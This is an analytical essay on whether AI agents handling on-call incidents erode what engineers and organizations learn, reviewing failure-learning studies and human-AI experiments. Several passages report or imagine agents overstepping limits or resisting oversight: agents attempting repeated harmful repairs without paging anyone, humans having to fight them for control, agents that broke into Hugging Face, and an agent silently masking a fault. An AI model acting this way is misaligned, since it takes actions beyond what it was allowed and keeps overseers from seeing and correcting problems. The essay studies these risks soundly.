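*On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) proposes that agents answer every alert first. They would investigate, fix what they can, and page an engineer only for problems they cannot work out, passing on the evidence they have gathered. Tane is building a company, Polylane, on this idea.

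Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects handing incidents to AI agents to work in many cases and then to fail badly on a complex one. He fears that the agents will not page anyone at first, but will try a repair that makes things worse and then try another. When people finally join, they will have to work out the original fault, the effect of each failed repair and what the agents are still doing, and they may have to fight the agents for control. Engineers can usually predict how a colleague will behave, but Hochstein thinks agents are much harder to predict. He points to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

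Even an engineer who had lost no skill would face a harder problem than if she had been there from the start. Bainbridge also described how automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Suppose an agent at the shop added a little database capacity every night as the inventory job grew. Checkouts would work for months, and the engineers would first learn of the problem when there was no more capacity to add.

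If an alert persists after a repair, Google's agent investigates further and chooses another action. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that the control system rehearses an action before carrying it out and limits how many the agent can take, and that engineers can pause all agents at once. When the agent gives up, it posts its whole investigation for the person taking over.

The pause control should prevent the fight that Hochstein imagines. The posted history helps less if the agent's reasoning went wrong early on, because the engineer then has to find the mistake in a long, confidently worded account while customers wait. Tane would also have agents check every code change for possible harm before release. That could make such incidents rarer, but it would also make them less familiar to the people who have to deal with them.

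Engineers would still learn something from an incident like this, including how their agent behaves under stress. But those lessons about the agent may not hold once the company switches to the next model.

### More events examined, and a longer memory

One argument for agents is that human attention is scarce. Tane argues that companies set their alerts to go off late because waking an engineer is expensive. Agents cost very little to run, so a company that runs fifty checks today could run thousands. Agents could investigate a response time that has crept up by 3%, or a queue that deviates slightly from its weekly pattern, and record their reasoning for each false alarm they close.

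If near misses contain lessons that accidents are too rare to provide, having agents investigate them should help a company learn. An agent could have investigated the near miss in the shop's payments service on the day it happened. People who fear punishment may not report a near miss, but an agent reading the logs doesn't need their report. Somebody still has to act on what the agent finds, and managers who don't want to hear bad news can ignore many small findings more easily than one angry engineer.

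Agents can also preserve more of what happened during an incident. At Google, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an AI system reconstructs what human responders did from their chat messages, notes and commands. The reconstruction includes the explanations they considered, even the wrong ones, which a runbook leaves out. Google also stores a full record of every run of its agent. These records remain when an engineer resigns, unlike anything that only she knew.

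A lesson stored in software still counts as organizational learning, so a company could learn more by using agents even if its engineers learned less. Whether that is enough depends on how long the stored lessons remain usable.

*Fading Memories* (Gerlach and Lange, 2026) argues that repeatedly using and repairing a machine-learning system can speed up the loss of knowledge in an organization. Such a system makes predictions from past data, so its predictions become less accurate as the organization changes, and people have to repair it. This theory fits a prediction model trained on old data better than an agent that reads live logs. But an agent's library of past lessons also goes out of date, and someone has to know the system well enough to notice which entries are wrong.

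Stored lessons can also keep a company from finding better ones. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) proposes packaging a company's procedures so that agents can follow them, and concedes that this risks such a "competency trap". To reduce the risk, it suggests letting agents reason from scratch where no procedure exists, giving them more freedom when little is at stake, and having staff add new procedures from their own operational experience. The last suggestion assumes that staff still get such experience.

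Tane offers sceptics a test. For two weeks, an agent posts its analysis of a team's noisiest alert before any engineer looks, and the team counts how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent did not. This is a simple way to find out whether the agent can handle that alert. But the noisiest alert is probably among the easiest, and two weeks is too short to show whether relying on the agent makes engineers forget what they know.

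### Models of people and machines learning together

Management scholars and economists have studied in general terms what happens when machines take over part of an organization's learning. In *Unlocking the Impact of Machine Learning on Organizational Learning*, Lee, Sturm and Lee describe this research as largely theoretical and its predictions as inconclusive.

In *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) predict that replacing people's decisions with machine learning leaves an organization with less varied routines and less knowledge of why those routines work. They argue that this worsens learning myopia, a tendency to concentrate on the here and now. Their theory, which is verbal rather than mathematical, assumes that organizations learn well because people engage with their surroundings, try different ways of doing things and reason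 about causes, whereas machine learning relies on statistical patterns.

Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a system that picks the best five of 100 job applicants in seconds but may pass over an excellent one who doesn't fit its statistical model. He adds that the research did not consider generative AI. An agent that proposes several explanations for an outage and checks each against the logs doesn't fit the theory's description of a machine very well. The point about variety still applies if every team in a company relies on the same agent.

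In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues reach a more favourable result using computer simulations of many learners. They assume that machines, like people, can add to the organization's stock of knowledge. In the simulations, machine learning reduced the need for people to explore new ideas. Human adjustments to the machines mostly helped, but under some conditions they did harm. Relying on machine-made knowledge could help an organization in a turbulent environment, provided it invested heavily in setting up the machines and coordinated them well with people.

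Software operations are turbulent, so this result favours companies that set up their agents carefully. The result follows partly from the assumption that machines contribute knowledge of their own, which supporters of the opposing theory largely reject. A field case in Sturm's *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023) gives the assumption some support. A group of traders and a trading system learned from each other and did better together than either did alone. But traders see profits and losses constantly, while an on-call team may wait months for an outage that tests its beliefs.

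*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) presents an economic model in which novices acquire practical skill by working beside experts, and no contract can fully cover this teaching because nobody can verify it. In the model, better automation of entry-level work raises output immediately but can slow growth if it moves novices away from the best experts, even when no entry-level jobs disappear. Technology that brings more novices to the best experts has the opposite effect. For an on-call team, this suggests that whom junior engineers work with may matter, as well as how many incidents they handle.

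Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a wider effect, which they call knowledge collapse. According to the summary in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a person who works on a problem gains knowledge for herself and adds a little to a common stock. If AI gives her the answer, she may stop making the effort, and the stock shrinks. More accurate AI therefore doesn't always leave people better off. The outcome depends on how much people cut their effort when AI is available, which nobody has measured. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also criticizes the assumption that AI cannot add general knowledge to the stock. That assumption looks doubtful for incident work because Google's agents already write up lessons from incidents for other agents, though it is unclear how good those lessons are.

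### How an average can hide erosion

Kalache predicts that incidents will be resolved faster on average but that hard ones will take longer. This is difficult to test, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose eight engineers handle 200 incidents a year, with one engineer per incident. The 190 routine incidents take 40 minutes each, and the 10 hard ones take 180 minutes each. The team then gives the routine incidents to an agent, which resolves each in 10 minutes.

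Each engineer used to handle 25 incidents a year and now handles 1.25 on average. If the hard incidents fall to the engineers at random, about a quarter of the team will handle none in a given year. The agent saves the engineers 7,600 minutes of work in total, or about 16 hours each, and they could spend some of that time on drills.

Now suppose that the engineers get worse at the hard incidents, which take *h* minutes each instead of 180. The total time spent in incidents rises only if

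190 × 10 + 10*h* > 190 × 40 + 10 × 180

which means that *h* has to exceed 750 minutes. The engineers could take four times as long over every hard incident, and the team's average would still improve.

A minute of a hard incident usually costs more than a minute of a routine one, because more customers are affected. If it costs *w* times as much, the company is worse off once

*h* > 180 + 570/*w*

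With *w* at 20, the threshold is 208.5 minutes, an increase of only 16%. The table compares the year before the agent with two possible years after it, with losses measured in routine minutes and *w* still at 20.

| | Before the agent | With the agent, hard incidents still take 180 minutes | With the agent, hard incidents take 270 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per incident | 47 minutes | 18.5 minutes | 23 minutes |
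| Total time | 9,400 minutes | 3,700 minutes | 4,600 minutes |
| Total cost | 43,600 | 37,900 | 55,900 |

In the last column, the average has halved, but incidents cost the company 28% more than before. If hard incidents stay at 180 minutes, the agent cuts the cost by 13%, so the example isn't an argument against agents. It does show that a company can learn little from a falling average about the incidents that matter most.

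Tracking hard incidents separately would help, but ten a year are too few to reveal a small change. If their lengths have a standard deviation of 90 minutes, the average of ten has a standard error of about 28 minutes, as large as the increase that would cancel the company's gain. Even a clear increase could mean either that the engineers are out of practice, as Kalache predicts, or that they are joining late, after the failed repairs that Hochstein fears. To distinguish these explanations, the company would have to stage a fault, keep agents away from it, and time its engineers on it.

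## Studies of learning from failures and near misses before AI agents

Ten hard incidents a year are too few to show whether one on-call team is learning. Researchers who studied failure before AI agents existed had the same problem. Some pooled the records of many organizations over many years, and others observed people at work and counted what they did. None studied a machine that makes repairs, but they measured things that agents could change, such as which failures people learn from, how long the lessons last, and what happens to a fault that somebody fixes quickly without telling anyone.

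### Airlines with varied accidents

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether airlines learn more from accidents with many different causes or from accidents with the same few. They used official reports on 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997. Two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories, and the researchers measured variety as

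H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

where p_i is the share of causes that fall in category i. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and a pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. Haunschild and Sullivan then checked whether an airline's scores over the previous three years predicted its accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. They allowed for its size, age, profits and number of earlier events.

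Airlines whose past events had more varied causes later had fewer events. The average rate was 4.07 events per 100,000 departures. A rise of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events, and the same rise across events with 1.66 fewer. The largest carriers were an exception and seemed to improve with the experience of the whole industry instead.

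An executive at one airline described how different kinds of accidents can help an airline learn. A pilot had taken off without de-icing the plane, and within a year a maintenance crew forgot to replace the covers on an engine drive. Because the two accidents had so little in common, the airline looked for an underlying cause and found its own emphasis on leaving on time. Two pilot errors in a row would have made it easier to blame the pilots.

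The statistics cannot fully separate variety from quantity. Airlines with more accidents usually have more kinds of accident, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.82. Careful investigation might also produce both a longer list of causes and better prevention. Haunschild and Sullivan could not observe what each airline did after an accident, so they inferred the deeper search for causes from the falling rates.

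### Rocket launches and a flaw in the usual method

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared learning from failure with learning from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they examined more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail again. After a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes.

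If knowledge kept fading at those rates, half of what was learned from failures would be gone in about six years, and half of what was learned from successes in eight months. But these percentages come from a term in a statistical model, and nobody tested what the engineers remembered. The 34% retained from successes may also be a share of very little. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) reports that the researchers found little significant learning from success in this industry, though they allow that it may occur elsewhere.

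*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that a common statistical method can produce this pattern even if nobody has learned anything. The method predicts each outcome from the numbers of earlier successes and earlier failures. Suppose a rocket's first seven launches are three successes, a failure, two successes and another failure, all by chance. Among the four launches with no earlier failure, the failed one must come last, after the most successes, because every launch after it has an earlier failure. The same is true of the three launches with one earlier failure. So among launches with the same number of earlier failures, earlier successes seem to lead to failure. The method offsets this false effect by making earlier failures seem to prevent failure. It produced a significant effect in most of 1,000 sets of random data.

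The paper lists the launch study and the airline study among those that used similar methods. It does not rerun either, and it notes that differences in detail may have protected them from the problem. The airline study is probably the less vulnerable of the two, because it counted only the last three years of events, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends, and because its main result concerns the variety of causes.

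The researchers then ran a more reliable test on more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. They asked whether the next patients at a hospital did better after a patient died within a day of surgery. They found no sign of this. The next patient's risk of dying within a day was, if anything, 0.7 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1.2%. Earlier deaths, up to ten transplants back, generally made no difference. Hospitals averaged one transplant every nine days, so the test covers about three months and would miss any improvement at a hospital that took a year to change its procedures.

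### Attention fades after a serious error

Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, argue that organizations learn from serious errors, forget, and then learn again. They developed the theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents and tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced newly approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004 (146 firms, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don’t some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review).

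After a serious error with a drug, firms ran more extensive clinical trials, published more about the results, and paid less attention to other aims, such as innovation. Over time the effect on safety weakened and firms turned back to their other aims, which led to new errors. Polidoro attributes this to the press and the public losing interest, and to early success in preventing a repeat, which gives the firm a false sense of security.

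The launch study, where lessons from failure lasted for years, may still be consistent with the drug study, because it estimated the effect on later failures, whereas the drug study tracked what firms put their effort into. A firm may still know what went wrong long after it stops paying for the extra trials. The drug study also doesn't show that patients came to less harm while the effort lasted, since trials and publications are only signs of a concern with safety.

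### Good repairs that hide causes

Organizations rarely investigate small failures. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) report 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, eight of them chosen for excellent nursing. The observers recorded 194 failures, of which 28 were errors, such as preparing a patient for a procedure she did not need, and 166 were problems, such as missing medicines or broken equipment.

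For 93% of the problems, nurses made only a first-order fix, meaning they got what the patient needed and did nothing more. Tucker and Edmondson counted the other 7% as second-order responses, but these included simply mentioning the problem to a manager or the department responsible. The share of problems whose causes anyone removed may therefore have been even lower.

A night nurse ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, including extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients soon had clean beds, but the people who supplied the linen did not learn that they had sent too little, and the other unit now had less.

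Skilled workarounds suppress learning because they remove the disruption that would have alerted somebody able to fix the cause. The Harvard Gazette (2002) reports that the most experienced nurses were especially deft at them. Nurses also lost 33 minutes of every eight-hour shift to failures of this kind, which left less time to pursue causes. Most of the nurses whom the researchers asked said they felt gratified when they got round an obstacle. Reputation mattered too, since 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to cope alone. Managers who hear no complaints can easily conclude all is well.

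Tucker and Edmondson conclude that the best employee for organizational learning is a "noisy complainer", who fixes the problem and also tells the manager and the supply department. An oncology nurse did something like this when a colleague from intensive care left a specialized bed on her ward. She returned the bed, then called the intensive care manager to explain what had happened, first saying that she didn't want to get anyone into trouble.

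The 93% figure comes from a direct count, but the explanation for it is based on interviews and reasoning. The observers did not follow problems to see whether they recurred, and they had no comparison group of nurses who were worse at workarounds. Lack of time alone might explain much of the pattern.

### Getting people to report

A hospital unit that makes fewer errors than another can record more of them if its staff report a larger share. For example, a unit with 20 errors whose staff report nine in ten will record 18, while a unit with 40 errors whose staff report one in ten will record only 4. Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, encountered this problem in a study of drug errors in eight hospital units. She had expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but found that they had higher recorded rates. The highest rate was more than ten times the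 lowest, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

To find out why, she asked a second researcher, who did not know her results or hypotheses, to interview and observe the staff. He found that units differed in how safe people felt about admitting mistakes. A nurse in a punitive unit said that after making an error she "was made to feel like a two-year-old" (*Secret Errors Kill*, Harvard Magazine, 2001). In the units with the most reports, nurses considered it natural to document errors. The study covered only eight units and could not count the errors that staff had hidden. It is better evidence that raw error counts mislead than that openness makes patients safer.

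American aviation tried to make reporting safe through law and administration. In December 1974, an airliner descending towards Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

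The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976. NASA runs it with money from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which, unlike NASA, can punish pilots. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying information and add the report to a public database.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record it, but it waives the fine or suspension for a person who reported within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and the person had no other in the past five years. By the late 2010s the system was receiving roughly 100,000 reports a year.

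This volume of reports shows that people will report their own mistakes if a trusted outsider protects them. It cannot show how common any hazard is, because reporting is voluntary and immunity gives people who fear a penalty an extra reason to report. It also does not prove that the system made flying safer, since aircraft, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades.

### Near misses taken as proof of safety

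People also have to recognize a near miss before they can report it. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. Insulation broke off again when Columbia launched in January 2003, which led to the loss of the shuttle and its crew of seven. NASA then stopped shuttle flights, and a major investigation produced 29 recommendations.

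Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, propose that managers judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one of their experiments, participants directing a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on through bad weather or wait. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but the group that also received a paragraph of near-miss information was more willing to drive on. Their explanation is that the risk people feel can fall while the calculated risk stays the same.

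Feeling safer after a near miss is sometimes reasonable, because each storm a rover survives is some evidence that it can survive storms. But a single lucky escape is strong evidence that a hazard exists and only weak evidence that it is harmless. The near miss in the invented shop's payments service should have made its engineers more worried about retries, even though no customer noticed anything.

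How people interpret a near miss seems to matter. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) quotes later research by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people took more risks if they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Emphasis from leaders may also help. *What Your Company Can Learn from NASA's Tragedies* (2014) describes a study of NASA in which recognition of near misses rose when the importance of a project was stressed.

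Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley examined US airlines from 1990 to 2007 in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016), because experiments with invented missions cannot show what experienced organizations do. Airlines had fewer accidents after an accident of their own or at another airline. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those that gave no clear warning of serious harm. The researchers again inferred learning from later accident rates, but their results fit the experiments. The results also suggest that organizations learn little from a near miss unless somebody points out how it could have ended.

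### How engineers use old postmortems

J. Paul Reed, an engineer at Netflix, found a company where people read old postmortems, though some participants in the STELLA workshop thought that hardly anyone does. For the study he describes in ACM Queue, he collected postmortem templates from across the software industry, then watched 12 engineers from the company's development, operations and security teams for three months to see what they did with the finished documents.

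Each team used the documents differently. Operations engineers looked for trends and updated their documentation. Developers used them to specify new work and to recover forgotten reasons for old decisions. Security engineers used past incidents to decide what to work on next. All of the teams also corrected their mental models. Engineers learned from one document that a service still called another during a particular kind of failure, a dependency they thought they had removed. Another incident showed that a customer support team in a different state had been handling many security problems with no way to reach the security engineers. The company put the two groups in touch and arranged training.

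Most companies seem to want something narrower from postmortems. In industry survey data that Reed cites, 91% of respondents saw recording follow-up tasks as a postmortem's core purpose. At the company he watched, teams usually settled follow-up tasks before the meeting and could decide not to do them. They spent most of the meeting discussing what each team had believed about the system and where those beliefs had differed.

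Reed chose this company because it performed well, and he did not test whether the engineers' corrected models were accurate. He also chose not to examine how people had produced the documents. His study is therefore good evidence that people who missed an incident can later learn from a written postmortem, but it can't show whether they would learn equally well from one drafted by AI.

### An agent in the nurse's place

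An agent that adds database capacity every night without telling anyone is doing what the nurse did with the linen. The customer is served, but the person who could remove the cause doesn't find out about the problem. This part of Tucker and Edmondson's finding should apply to agents too, because it depends on whether the information reaches that person, not on who makes the repair.

Tucker and Edmondson's explanation of why nurses kept quiet applies less well to AI agents. An agent has no patient waiting while it writes a note, and no reputation for self-reliance to protect. A company could require its agents to report every repair with almost no extra work, and by Tucker and Edmondson's lenient standard, all of its incidents would then get a second-order response. But somebody would still have to act on the reports. One nurse said that colleagues had stopped suggesting changes: "No one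 seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

In the hospital study, nurses dealt with every disruption themselves and still left nearly all the causes alone. The study therefore gives little support to the worry that engineers who sleep through an incident will have less reason to remove its cause. Engineers with fewer interruptions might have more time to remove the causes of incidents, but their companies might not let them use it that way. The drug firms' behaviour suggests that companies give safety work less priority when pressure eases.

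The airline results also complicate the case against agents. If an agent takes the repetitive incidents and leaves the unusual ones, engineers will see fewer but more varied failures, and variety was associated with improvement at the airlines. However, Haunschild and Sullivan measured accident rates at whole airlines, so their result doesn't show whether an individual engineer stays good at diagnosis. Variety also helped in the executive's example only because people compared the two accidents. An agent that investigates and closes each alert separately could miss a cause that two alerts share, unless the company has a person or another agent compare them.

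Fear of blame also remains when agents handle incidents. An agent doesn't need immunity, but its log may name the engineer whose change caused the incident. If managers use the log to punish people, engineers have a reason to limit what the agent can see or record. Companies, including AI labs that sell the agents, may also prefer not to publish the failures. If a new agent records near misses that nobody noticed before, the count will jump even though the service is no less safe, as in Edmondson's open units.

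Quiet, successful repairs are most likely to mislead managers who treat them as proof that the system is safe. Near misses are an imperfect comparison, because escaping one storm by luck is little evidence of escaping the next, while an agent that has fixed the same fault fifty times will probably fix it again. But some repairs also succeed by luck. In a review described in Stockholm School of Economics' *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020), Kristina Dahlin and colleagues call good outcomes of a faulty process "spurious successes". The term fits some of the SREGym repairs that followed a wrong diagnosis.

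## Experiments on people working with AI or automation

Researchers can study how AI affects learning by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Old accident records cannot show this effect. Experiments of this kind have tested whether a language model can write a sound account of an incident, how much people learn while an assistant helps them, and whether they notice when the assistant is wrong. A study of airline pilots adds evidence on which skills last through years of automation.

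### Incident summaries at Google

The experiment closest to incident work took place at Google, where security analysts end each investigation by writing a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers, which other analysts also learn from. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) gave a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, the investigation notes from 50 closed incidents and had it write its own summaries. The incidents dated from 2022 and 2023 and included malware infections, phishing and break-ins to cloud servers. Eighteen analysts took part, two-thirds of whom had more than ten years' experience.

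Fifteen of the analysts read the notes on an incident and chose between the original human summary and the AI's, labelled only A and B. They preferred the human one in 128 of 211 comparisons, or 61%. They said the AI summary left out important details in 35% of cases and contained factual errors in 42%, while they found factual errors in 4% of the human summaries. Yet they praised the AI summary as more complete in 41% of cases.

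One AI summary used the incident's internal code name as the name of the malware. Another stated that security software had blocked some malware before it ran, when its first stage had run. A third described a project owner as improving security, which the notes did not mention. A reader who had not worked on the incident would have trouble spotting such errors, and a company could believe that its defences had worked better than they did.

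These error rates are out of date, because the experiment ran in 2024 on a model far weaker than those of late 2026. The prompt also asked for two or three sentences without technical words, which explains some of the missing details. A newer system still made a similar mistake. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI companion that drafts verdicts on security alerts. The companion disagreed outright with the analysts on seven tickets, each time calling activity malicious that the analyst considered harmless. Only one of the seven was a clear error by the AI, which had reported a malware sample from the alert's reference material as though it were on the machine. The paper treats the analyst's correction as a sign of vigilance, but a count of disagreements leaves out any errors that the analysts accepted.

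Kramer and colleagues then had analysts write 142 summaries, 75 of them by editing an AI draft and the rest from scratch. The analysts corrected facts in 59% of the drafts, and in the median case they changed about a quarter of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the unedited drafts. They preferred the edited summaries in 77% of 150 comparisons and the drafts in 11%.

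The 77% probably overstates what the AI contributed. Analysts had written the originals in the course of their work, perhaps in a hurry, while those in the experiment had instructions listing what a good summary contains. It would have been fairer to compare the edited drafts with the summaries that people wrote from scratch in the same experiment, but the two judges did not do this. Of the 13 people who edited drafts and answered a survey, only five thought they produced better summaries with AI. Five thought they did better from scratch, and three saw no difference.

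Kramer and colleagues measured only very short documents and did not test what the writers or readers knew afterwards. One analyst volunteered that writing a summary "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case", which helps with checking that the investigation followed every lead and with remembering the incident weeks later. Hochstein fears that engineers will lose this benefit if AI writes their postmortems. The experiment could not detect this loss because the analysts were writing up closed incidents from notes and had no live investigation to reflect on. A company that adopts AI drafts could get better summaries while its analysts understand their incidents less well.

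### What programmers learn with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it as fast as they could. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could see their code and write the whole solution. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

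People with the AI assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than people without it, which is about 15% of the available points, though the paper gives 17%. According to The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds*, the averages were around 50% with AI and 65% without. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person without AI would outscore a random person with it about 70% of the time. With only 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time on average, although everyone who had it finished both tasks and four people without it did not.

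Shen and Tamkin told the comparison group not to use AI, but in two early pilots between a quarter and a third of that group used it anyway. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings to make sure it did not happen again. Their result runs against the commercial interest of Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which bear most directly on incident work. People without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, while people with AI typically ran into one. Many of the extra errors involved concepts that the quiz covered. This is only modest support for the idea that people learn from failures they have to explain for themselves, because Shen and Tamkin had not planned the breakdown by question type in advance, and because an error in one's own twenty-minute exercise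 is much simpler than an outage.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched what its users did and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then had it write all the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
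| Asked it again and again to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The participants who kept handing their errors to the assistant were most like an engineer who leaves diagnosis to an agent, and they were the slowest and scored the lowest. Those who asked only about concepts did about as well as the people without AI. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to work. Curious people may ask more questions and also remember more, whatever tool they use. The table therefore can't show that an engineer who approves fixes without reading them would learn more if her company required her to ask about them.

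Shen and Tamkin expected a greater loss with agents, which need even less from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who used an agent understood the program they had just made. That understanding is closer to an engineer's mental model of her own service than the general skill measured by a quiz on a library. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their files directly. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

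The agent's users built more accurate pages in less time. But on a test they then took without seeing their code, they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower than the chatbot's users. The test asked what was in the code and what would happen if part of it changed. One student wrote, "I didn't have to think at all." Novices with the agent produced pages as accurate as those of more skilled students but understood them less, so a teacher or manager could not have told the two groups apart from the finished pages alone.

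The students also had to add features to their own pages without the agent, much as an engineer has to take over when an agent fails. The two groups did about equally well. Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that cancel out: the agent's users began with better code but knew less about it. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version, the agent's users did worse. That adjustment may bias the comparison against the agent, since a student who built a mediocre page with an agent's help is probably weaker than one who built an equally mediocre page alone. Even without it, the result does not fully support either side of the argument about incidents, because the agent's users understood less but the better code made up for that on a short task. The agent's work would compensate less in a hard outage, where the agent may leave behind several failed repairs.

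Reviewing the agent's edits helped only partly. The seven students who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for the six who let changes through by typing the next request. The careful reviewers also knew more about web programming at the start, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. An engineer who carefully approves an agent's fixes may therefore learn less than one who does the work.

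Losing patience could matter as much as losing knowledge. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. Those who had used AI for tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension then did worse without it and gave up more often. Liu's explanation is that they had come to expect immediate answers. In hard incidents, the first few explanations fail, so an engineer who gives up early would be at a particular disadvantage.

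The AI's design also matters. In *AI Cosmos* (2026), learners who used a system built for teaching gained 0.56 standard deviations more than learners who used a plain assistant. This suggests that part of the harm comes from tools built to finish the task as quickly as possible, though the comparison doesn't show whether learners who used the teaching system learned more than they would have without AI.

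### Wrong predictions and false reassurance

If people miss an agent's wrong diagnosis, it can end up in the postmortem as a false lesson. Experiments on whether people catch an agent's errors are therefore relevant even if they do not measure learning.

Bad AI predictions hurt people's judgment more than good ones help it, according to a widely repeated finding that appears to come from an experiment by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods. They recruited 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten real intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about each patient. Participants reviewed some cases without AI and the rest with a predicted chance of an emergency, AI notes pointing to relevant data, or both.

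In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers report that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the AI's predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) gives rounder figures of 50% to 60% better and more than 100% worse.

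The percentages measure how well participants told emergencies from other cases, so a decline can exceed 100%. Suppose that without AI, participants rate their concern at 7 out of 10 on average for emergency patients and 4 for the others, a gap of three points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline means that they worry slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

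The finding concerns the extremes, so it does not show that AI made the participants worse overall. If an AI's predictions were always either fully correct, improving performance by 60%, or fully misleading, worsening it by 108% (the midpoints of the two ranges), average performance would fall only if more than about 36% of the predictions were misleading. A hospital might still refuse an AI that misled nurses one time in twenty, because a missed emergency does far more harm than a slightly better judgment about a routine patient does good.

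In the nursing experiment, the misleading predictions included cases that participants handled easily on their own, so the AI made them worse at work they could already do. The notes pointing to relevant data made little difference, even when those data did not support the prediction. On-call agents often post evidence beside their conclusion so that an engineer can check it, but the experiment suggests that the engineer may follow the conclusion even when the evidence does not support it. Most participants were students, though, and an engineer who has run a service for five years may be harder to mislead.

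In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) had 167 professional security analysts each sort 25 suspicious emails. Some of them saw verdicts from an AI agent sold by Microsoft, Bono's employer. Bono planted two wrong verdicts in each analyst's queue, one flagging a harmless email and one clearing a malicious one.

| The agent's wrong verdict | Analysts who saw the verdict and got the email wrong | Analysts without AI who got the email wrong |
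|---|---|---|
| Flagged a harmless email as malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Cleared a malicious email | 46% | 17% |

The analysts seem to have checked the agent's alarms and trusted its all-clears. They had some reason to, because Bono had told them that its alarms were right 80% of the time and its all-clears 95% of the time. With the agent, analysts found between three and six and a half times as many malicious emails per minute as they did without it, depending on how accurate the agent was and how common malicious emails were. Most of that gain came from not showing them the emails the agent had cleared. Bono concludes that there is little point in having people review those emails, since they will probably agree with the agent.

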